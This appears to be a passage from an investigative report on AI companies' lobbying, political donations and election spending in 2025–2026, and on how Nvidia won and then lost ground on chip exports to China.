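The timing of Nvidia's spending fits poorly with the simplest versions of both explanations. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. Nvidia's lobbying spending fell by about a third in the second quarter, then tripled in the third, which began two weeks before the reversal. A surge in lobbying therefore did not win the reversal, although Nvidia was already spending far more than in 2024. Its spending also did not jump as soon as the threat appeared. Huang's meetings with Trump fit the dates better than either explanation.

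The idea that threats and opportunities drive spending fits the industry-wide evidence well. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms had earned almost $420 million from AI-related work since 2019, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. About $170 million came in 2023 and 2024, under Biden, so the boom began before companies had a president as friendly as Trump. Lobbyists quoted in the Financial Times said the industry was spending more because it faced more political fights and wanted a permanent presence in Washington, according to a summary by the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no (*KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). POGO reports that members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current session, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

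Even Issue One sometimes describes spending this way. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* presents the companies' lobbying in early 2026 as part of a "desperate campaign of damage control" after defeats in court.

The economist Jonathan Ernest of Case Western Reserve University told Raw Story that companies were spending more because lobbying had become more likely to succeed and the possible gains were larger. He also expected them to find it less useful once they felt sure of a friendly administration. If so, a company might spend most when the outcome is uncertain and cut back after it wins, as Nvidia did. But Ernest also assumes that lobbying works at least some of the time. Companies that respond to a threat by hiring lobbyists presumably expect them to help, so lobbying could still affect policy even if policy drives how much companies spend.

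### The companies' own account, and their quarrels

The eight companies in Issue One's study declined to comment to Raw Story or did not respond, and Nvidia did not answer Transformer's questions. Companies have explained their lobbying mostly in scattered remarks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Bloomberg Government that AI would affect everyone, as the printing press and electricity had, and so "everyone should care about AI policy". Ian Kalin, who runs the defense AI company TurbineOne, said his firm needed "expert guides" to Washington, where some officials still can't tell one chatbot from another. Both men describe lobbying mainly as explaining a new technology to people who are about to make rules for it.

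OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also explained his donation. After he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, he praised the administration's willingness "to engage directly with the AI community" and its focus on growth. By his account, he was supporting a president who already agreed with him. Critics see the gift as a payment, and we can't tell from its size who is right.

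The companies also want different things. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such sales defeat their own purpose because even older American chips help Chinese companies build better models, which then compete with American ones. Krishnan replies that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with Zuckerberg and Musk about testing new models. POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight. Other industries also lobby against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Its chairman, Mitch Glazier, said the administration had moved toward the association's position between May and December.

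A decision that favors one tech company often hurts another. State AI laws are the main exception, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all pressed the White House to override them. Congress refused twice in 2025 to do so, once by a Senate vote of 99 to 1, and Trump had to fall back on an executive order. Lobbying budgets should have counted most on this issue, because so much of the money was on one side.

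### Where the explanations part

Four questions can help to separate these accounts, because each account leads to different expectations.

- Did policy reverse after a company asked? Trump's repeal of Biden's order kept an old promise, which is what one would expect from conviction. If the administration dropped its own recent policy after a chief executive's visit, that points to influence. It would still leave open whether a donation, a friendship or a good argument changed the president's mind.
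- Did companies that spent more do better? If lobbying money buys policy, the biggest spenders should win most often, and companies that cut their budgets should lose ground. If access matters more, executives whom Trump likes should win whatever their companies spend. And if threats drive spending, some of the fastest-growing budgets will belong to companies in trouble.
- Did the decisions deliver anything of value? Within days of Trump's decision on the H200 in December 2025, Sacks was saying that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Permission to sell is worth little without buyers, and a company that could dictate policy would presumably have asked for something more useful.
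- Did they survive opposition? In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, Bannon among them, asked the president to require government approval of powerful AI models, as Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported. An administration acting on conviction should hold out against such pressure. Gains that rest on a phone call may last only until someone else calls, while influence spread across Congress should produce statutes, which are much harder to undo.

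## Donations, hires and meetings that lobbying reports leave out

The $109 million paid for lobbyists, their offices and the research behind their arguments. Technology companies and their executives also gave money to Trump's inauguration, the new White House ballroom and election groups. These gifts don't count as federal lobbying, and some were larger than the giver's whole lobbying budget. The recipient determines how much the public can learn about a gift and how soon.

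### Gifts to Trump's projects

An inaugural committee pays for the festivities at a president's inauguration and may accept gifts of any size from American companies and citizens. It must report donors of $200 or more to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 90 days, so the donors to Trump's January 2025 inauguration became public that April. The committee raised $239 million, more than double Trump's own record from 2017. Public Citizen traces $35 million of it to technology companies and executives, and another $15 million to the cryptocurrency business.

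Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple each gave $1 million. Altman said that Trump would "lead our country into the age of A.I." and that he was eager to help keep America ahead. Because so many rivals gave the same amount, the donations probably gave none of them an advantage over the others, though a company that gave nothing might have stood out.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires disclosure of some of this money. Besides the quarterly reports, lobbyists and the organizations that employ them file Form LD-203 twice a year, listing their campaign contributions and their gifts to inaugural committees and presidential libraries. An executive who isn't a registered lobbyist doesn't file one, so a personal gift like Altman's appears only in the inaugural committee's own report.

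Two companies gave money to Trump's projects by settling lawsuits. He had sued Meta and Google after Facebook and YouTube suspended his accounts following the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled in January 2025 and agreed to put $22 million toward his presidential library. Google settled in September and agreed to put the same amount toward the ballroom. Both companies had fought the lawsuits for years while he was out of office, so his return to power probably explains the timing. Still, a company might well pay to end a lawsuit brought by a sitting president without expecting any favor in return.

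The ballroom replaces the East Wing of the White House, which Trump had demolished in 2025. A charity, the Trust for the National Mall, collects the donations, and charities don't have to publish their donors' names. The White House released a list of names that October, without amounts. Public Citizen counts nine technology companies among the donors: Amazon, Apple, Google, HP, Meta, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Google's $22 million donation is public because it was part of a legal settlement. Apple spent $10 million on lobbying, but the public can't tell whether it gave more than that to the ballroom.

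Amazon also agreed to pay $40 million for a documentary about Melania Trump. The deal counts as ordinary business, and neither lobbying law nor election law requires a company to report it. The next-highest offer, from Disney, was $14 million. Melania Trump was to receive more than 70 percent of the money, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Public Citizen cites. By early March 2026 the film had earned $16.6 million, less than half of what Amazon had spent on promotion alone. The gap between the two bids suggests that Amazon wanted more than a film, although companies sometimes overpay for films.

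### The $25 million gift to MAGA Inc.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It must name its donors to the FEC, though in a year without federal elections it can report them just twice. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, made their gift to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. The gift became public around the new year, and Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) covered it on January 2. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws in December, so people debating the order then could not have known about the gift.

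The Brockmans supplied about a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in those six months. The super PAC ended the year with $294 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. Brockman's largest previous political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy reported, citing his interview with WIRED. In that interview, which Gizmodo also quotes, he called himself apolitical and said the most important thing was getting AI right and "making that benefit everyone".

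Altman's other company, Tools for Humanity, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million days before the inauguration. None of this money appears in OpenAI's lobbying reports. The Brockmans' gift alone was more than eight times what OpenAI's for-profit company spent on lobbying in 2025.

Public Citizen's $653 million total for gifts and election spending combines about $545 million in election money, $35 million for the inauguration, and $73 million in settlements and other payments, including Amazon's payment to Melania Trump. Elon Musk and his companies gave $361 million of the total, and Jeff and Janine Yass, investors in ByteDance, gave $116 million. Without them, the total falls to about $176 million. That figure is a better guide to what the rest of the industry gave, since Musk and the Yasses also have political interests that have little to do with technology policy.

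### Who paid for the election campaigns

The AI industry began setting up its own election groups in August 2025, when investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million and pledged $25 million more. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, says it is hard to protect the public and encourage innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion".

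Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The network spent much less than that on races. It had spent $23.5 million by late June, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station citing OpenSecrets, and it spent about $10 million in the general election. It finished with just over $20 million. The $140 million probably included unpaid pledges or money for other kinds of advocacy.

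Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without them. It consists of three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In February, Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation. It restricted both gifts to public education and policy work and barred their use to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

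That condition has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's gift left more of other donors' money free for elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million. At that point, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. During the second quarter, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Other donors' money could easily cover that amount, and the nonprofit does not have to name those donors. Donations to Leading the Future, which wants less regulation, are easier to trace because a super PAC must list its donors.

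Some people at the AI companies did not side with their employers. Staff at Google and OpenAI contributed to Public First's super PAC, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Current and former OpenAI employees helped fund a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives set up in June to oppose Leading the Future.

Meta concentrated on the states, where legislatures have written most of the country's AI rules. It funds four political organizations for state races, including Forge the Future Project and American Technology Excellence Project. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that the groups were prepared to spend $65 million on candidates in states including California, Illinois and Texas. Meta says it expects nothing in return for its contributions, but it also says it supports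 candidates whose positions fit its policy views and business interests, so it can benefit from their election without asking them for anything.

Voters often could not have guessed who funded the advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 of them, and most did not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment and beating China, but not AI. In Florida, the opposing groups Leading the Future and Public First both supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws.

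### How the money did in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a quarter of that went into the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One of the candidates, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and the Public First network spent between $13 million and $15 million for him. Bores finished a close second.

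Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's most visible success, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the race had shown that AI was no longer a minor issue in politics. By then AI groups had spent money in 35 elections, and Fortune (2026) concluded that the companies were getting very little in return.

The groups then pulled back. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. As of late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI and the data centers it needs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

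*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would win at least 258 House seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

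The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the night as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost.

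Combined totals for AI and cryptocurrency make the AI groups' losses look larger than they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which tried and failed to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The AI money in White's list of losses comes to about $7 million, including almost $1 million from the Public First network. The AI groups lost most of the close general election races they entered, but they entered few and spent little on most.

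Win rates can also overstate a super PAC's success. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups spread small sums among candidates who are sure to win, which rewards friends and improves the group's record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI ones were modeled on, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive races, but about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

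The companies did much better in California. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the money given to outside groups working on state legislative races. One such group, California Leads, spent $17 million, mostly from Meta and Google. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that almost all the candidates favored by the new technology-funded groups won, and that at least nine Democrats with business backing are on their way to the legislature. Many of them beat more progressive Democrats who had union support.

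In one Assembly district in Orange and Los Angeles counties, interest groups spent $9.2 million within two months to attack Ada Briceño, a labor leader, and promote Mark Pulido, a city councilmember. Most of the money came from Meta, Google, Airbnb and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño says her own polling had her well ahead, and she blames the spending for her defeat. Losing candidates often blame outside money, but this was a very large sum for a legislative primary, and voters choosing between two little-known Democrats can't rely on party labels.

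Even in California, candidates backed by tech money sometimes lost. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* notes that most of the victories came in safe Democratic districts. It also reports that Jackie Elward, who made the spending an issue, won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco although a group funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million to support her opponent.

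### Beside the $109 million

The table compares the main sums with the 2025 lobbying total.

| Money | Amount ($ million) | As a share of $109 million | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology gifts to the inaugural fund | 35 | 32% | Donors and amounts, within 90 days |
| Settlement money from Meta and Google for Trump's projects | 44 | 40% | Amounts, at about the time of settlement |
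| Other ballroom gifts | Unknown | Unknown | Names of donors, but not amounts |
| The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. | 25 | 23% | Donor and amount, about four months later |
| AI super PACs' spending on Congress | 79 | 72% | Spending within days for large purchases; donors weeks or months later |
| Meta's planned spending on state races | 65 | 60% | Depends on the state; Meta also publishes its gifts twice a year |
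| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | 40 | 37% | Amounts, because Anthropic announced them |

Even without Musk, the industry's known gifts and election money for 2025 and 2026 come to about $250 million. This total also leaves out Anthropic's gifts, which partly overlap in purpose with the super PAC spending. It is roughly as large as the cost of two years of lobbying at the 2025 rate, which would be about $220 million.

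For some companies the difference is much larger. Google's $22 million for the ballroom was more than its Washington office reported spending on lobbying in all of 2025. Meta plans to spend about as much on state races as it spends on federal lobbying in two and a half years, and Anthropic gave Public First Action about 13 times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Nvidia's known gifts are smaller. It gave $1 million for the inauguration and $1 million to groups backing Trump or other Republicans, plus an unknown amount for the ballroom.

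Lobbying money goes to a company's own staff and the firms it hires, so an official who meets them gains nothing from it directly. Trump benefits when a company pays for his library or his ballroom. A million dollars given that way may buy more goodwill than a million spent on lobbyists, which makes the missing ballroom figures the most serious gap in the public record. The inaugural gifts, the settlements and the MAGA Inc. donation all came before the December 2025 decisions on state AI laws and the H200, while most of the election spending came afterward.

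### People who moved between government and industry

Form LD-2 lists a lobbyist's recent government jobs, but it doesn't cover executives who are not lobbyists. In January 2026 Meta made Dina Powell McCormick its president and vice chairman. She had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and her husband, Dave McCormick, is a Republican senator. Meta also hired C. J. Mahoney, a trade official in Trump's first term, as its chief legal officer. Meta says it obeys the cooling-off rules that restrict what former officials may do for a time after leaving government, but those rules have little effect on people who left years earlier.

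Outside firms sell similar connections. Dan Greenwood, who worked for Trump's first White House as a liaison to Congress, runs the defense practice at BGR, whose clients include Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. BGR's revenue from AI-related work rose 107 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Some paid advice does not appear in the filings. The defense company TurbineOne uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate to help plan its message on AI, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees are not disclosed.

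Others moved from industry into government. Michael Kratsios, who worked in Trump's first White House and then for the data company Scale AI, returned as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Gail Slater, once a lobbyist for an internet trade group, took over the Justice Department's antitrust division. Despite her industry background, people at first saw her as a strong enforcer. She left after a little over a year, apparently because lobbyists close to Trump considered her an obstacle to mergers.

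David Sacks's appointment raised the most serious ethics questions. He had given $400,000 to pro-Trump super PACs and hosted a $12 million fundraiser before Trump appointed him. He was able to stay at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, because he served as a "special government employee", a part-time status meant for outside experts. The New York Times later reported that he had kept at least 449 AI-related stakes. Sacks disputed the article.

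The criminal law on conflicts of interest also covers part-time officials, so Public Citizen goes too far when it says the status lets the administration avoid the normal ethics rules. But the White House can waive that law for an individual, and did so for Sacks. The number of stakes doesn't show their value, and almost any software company now has some tie to AI. Still, Sacks publicly argued for looser chip export rules and against state AI laws while he owned shares in the industry, and outsiders had little way to check how much he stood to gain.

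### Dinners and council seats

In the weeks after the 2024 election, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Google co-founder Sergey Brin dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Revels in Tech Titans Currying Favor at Private Dinners* (2024) contrasts this with 2016, when many business leaders kept their distance and hired well-connected lobbyists instead. The disclosure act covers talks with a president but not with a president-elect, so these dinners could not count as lobbying contacts, whatever the guests discussed.

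On September 4, 2025, Trump hosted a White House dinner for executives from OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and other companies to promote his AI strategy. Photographers recorded the dinner, but private meetings and phone calls, such as Jensen Huang's talks with Trump about chips, are harder to track. The Trump White House does not publish its visitor logs, so the public depends on what the participants choose to tell reporters.

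In March 2026 Trump named several of the same executives to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which presidents have usually filled largely with scientists. Public Citizen counts nine technology billionaires and one working scientist among the appointees. Zuckerberg, Brin and Huang are members, as are Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, so four of the companies in the $109 million tally have a founder or senior executive on the council. Its members could already reach the president without the council, which can only give advice and is required by federal law to hold most of its meetings in public.

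## Chip exports to China and what Nvidia gained

Permission to sell chips to China is the most concrete concession that the $109 million supposedly won. The decisions have known dates and terms, Jensen Huang met the president shortly before several of them, and House records now show how many chips the government licensed.

The Biden administration began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022, and Nvidia and AMD redesigned some products to stay within the limits, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia built the H20 after Biden tightened the limits in 2023. It could still sell that chip in China without a license when Trump took office, so it had a lot to lose from further restrictions.

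### The H20

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. No licenses followed for months, so the requirement worked as a ban, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Biden had never restricted the chip this tightly. The ban came days after Huang attended the $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and before he returned to the Chinese market. This timing weakens Transformer's suggestion that Huang got good value from the dinner because it preceded his return.

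In May the administration scrapped Biden's worldwide framework for chip exports. In the Associated Press report *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, Brown (2025) describes this as reversing limits on sales to a wide range of countries, but the framework had not yet taken effect. Scrapping it did not ease restrictions on sales to China, because older rules covered those.

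Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses for the H20. David Sacks defended the decision as a way to take customers from Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead said the sales were part of a trade truce in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. If Lutnick was right, Nvidia benefited from a deal that Trump made mainly to get the magnets.

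The administration kept the license requirement but said it would start granting licenses for chips that Nvidia and AMD had weakened for the Chinese market. The H200 and everything newer stayed barred. This put Nvidia roughly back where it had been under Biden, except that it now needed licenses to sell the weakened chips. Headlines such as Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* overstated the change.

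Huang met Trump again on August 6, and within days the government began issuing licenses on the understanding that Nvidia and AMD would give it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down. The arrangement was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security worries. Nvidia had gained almost nothing from the first concession, and sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October. After meeting Huang in early December, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said of the company, "They currently do not sell chips in China."

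### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In October the Senate passed a version of the annual defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, the measure to put American chip buyers first. Nvidia opposed the act, saying that it never turned away American customers to serve foreign ones and that the act would only restrict competition. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it, so companies in the $109 million tally were lobbying against each other.

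Huang came to Washington on December 3. He discussed export controls with Trump, Brown reports, and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters he wanted to ensure that "American companies have the best and the most and first". The bill Nvidia was fighting was based on a similar principle.

Rounds called the discussion "very healthy". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, skipped it and said he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source". The committee's top Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that Huang would rather "lobby Republicans in secret" than explain in public why Nvidia favored Chinese buyers over American companies that needed the same chips.

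Within days, congressional leaders published a final defense bill without the GAIN AI Act, as Nvidia had wanted. The White House had also urged Congress to drop the measure, so it's unclear whether Nvidia's lobbyists could have stopped it without that help.

On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, but it has more than six times the H20's processing power by BIS's measure. Trump's decision was the first to give Nvidia more in China than Biden had allowed.

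It was also hard to defend with the arguments officials had used in July, when Sacks stressed how outdated the H20 was. Huang had offered a new argument five days before the announcement, when he told reporters that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China" because the Chinese would not accept them, so the United States should offer the most competitive chips it could. The H20's poor sales supported his claim that China would not accept degraded chips, but they didn't show that selling a better chip was safe.

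*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reporting that the approval followed intense lobbying by Huang. An AI industry source close to Trump's circle told Transformer that Huang probably did not need to press further by then, because people around the president had already adopted his view. The two accounts are compatible, because Huang had been making his case for most of the year and a final meeting matters less when the president's advisers already agree.

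BIS turned the announcement into a rule in mid-January 2026, which is why some accounts date the approval to that month. The rule did not remove the license requirement. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse licenses for chips this powerful, and now it would judge each application on its merits. The limits on performance were just high enough to admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The main conditions were:

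- The seller had to show that American customers could get enough of the chip.
- Sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, measured in processing power.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The buyer had to have security procedures and could not put the chips to military use.

The government would collect its 25 percent through a tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China. This avoided a direct tax on exports.

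The first two conditions preserved part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose a month after Congress had dropped the bill. But the administration could waive or rewrite its own rule at any time, which it could not have done with the act.

Nvidia did not get everything it asked for. Huang had hoped to sell China a cut-down version of Blackwell, but Trump said in November 2025 that Blackwell chips were not for other countries. Direct sales of Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, to China remained barred throughout 2026.

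### The security case

Opponents of the sales point out that training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips, and China cannot yet make enough good ones. A chip that runs a shopping assistant can also run software for an army. Once it is in a Chinese data center, an American company has little control over how it is used. At a hearing in December 2026, Warren said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States.

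Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, described a race that will have a winner (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He listed three ways around the export rules: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and renting chips remotely. Each makes legal sales harder to defend, because officials can't be sure where a chip will end up or who will use it.

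Warren also argues that selling H200s to China may leave American customers waiting, because Nvidia can make only so many advanced chips in a year. This objection would hold even if every Chinese buyer were harmless, but it weakens as American customers move on to newer models.

Huang replied that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress in AI. The license applications are evidence against this. Nvidia and AMD asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and companies rarely seek that many chips if they can easily do without them. Huang had better support for his warning that restrictions would push China toward its own suppliers. Beijing did turn away American chips to protect Chinese ones, but it kept doing so after Washington had allowed the sales, which weakens the theory that selling H200s would take the market back from Huawei.

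### How many chips reached China

An H200 needs both an export license from BIS and import approval from Beijing to reach a Chinese data center. Most of the argument in Washington has been about the export license.

On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, gave Congress the first public account of deliveries. The department had approved about ten Chinese firms as buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but Kessler said there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

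On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips, or about 26 percent, from December 2025 through May 2026. Headlines such as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) are accurate, but readers could mistake the figure for the number sold. According to Inquisitr, the records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11.

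| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | Under 1% |
| All others | About 608,000 | 69% |

The four named companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China". That share is correct for approvals, but not necessarily for chips sent. The Pentagon also added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

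Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House committee, said Nvidia's applications also named two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. New York Times reporters had found that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Mast had proposed a bill to restrict these exports, so he had a reason to publish the worst of the records, but the committee released the license documents along with his description of them.

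Others thought the figures showed restraint. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested and called shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the market. Nvidia's spokesperson John Rizzo said the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because sellers can apply to export far more chips than they expect to deliver.

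Deliveries picked up after Kessler's testimony. On November 17 Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200 and related chips in China. If an H200 sells for about $30,000, that is around 80,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved. At that rate Nvidia would earn nearly $10 billion a year from these sales. That is far more than it made from the H20 after July 2025, but about a fifth of the $50 billion that export limits had reportedly cost it.

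On the same day, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, a market it had spent a year persuading Washington to open. Stanciuc reports that chips had been piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead also blamed Beijing for the limited sales.

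### Pressure inside BIS

The licenses may have received less scrutiny than Nvidia's account suggests. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over the objections of other departments.

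BIS answered that several agencies consult on its decisions. That doesn't contradict the report, since BIS can consult the Pentagon and then overrule it. The Commerce Department may lawfully overrule another department's objection, and that department can then appeal the decision. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's top Democrat, said BIS had cleared the applications "with little scrutiny".

The anonymous accounts describe what Kessler did but not why. He may have been responding to Nvidia, but the president had already announced the policy. Kessler's staff had also held up licenses for months, so he would have had his own reasons to speed them up.

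### Washington tightens the rules again

On a podcast in September 2025, Huang said that being called a "China hawk" was a badge of shame. This dismayed several people in and around the White House, where many officials were China hawks. Transformer reported that by March 2026, Huang and Sacks were at odds with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, to a lesser degree, Lutnick. Sacks, Nvidia's most prominent ally on the president's staff, left his post later that month.

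Congress and the press have questioned whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, diverted them to China.

On November 13 Bessent blamed Lutnick's department for delaying action on the flow of Nvidia chips (The New Indian Express, *Bessent blames Lutnick’s Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow*, 2026). Three days later BIS issued a remote-access rule that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Until then a Chinese AI company could rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, for example, without breaking the export rules, because the chips never entered China. BIS, which normally writes export rules, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one.

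Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, a year to the day after the closed meeting that Warren had complained about. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said this happened after computer makers had built the chips into systems for data centers and cloud companies. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said the users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem".

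In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He described Fleet Intelligence, a new system for detecting smuggled chips, but told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it. He also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

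Huang still wanted to sell chips to China. He argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad wherever the government allowed it, which Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called "totally unacceptable". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reports that the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The senators authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear on December 17.

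*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved three export-control measures into the next defense bill in July 2026, and that Beijing protested that they threatened global supply chains. Congress had declined to pass such measures a year earlier. Of the three new measures, the most important for Nvidia is Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. Right-wing influencers had attacked it online in what one of Transformer's sources called a paid campaign, though there is no evidence that Nvidia was involved.

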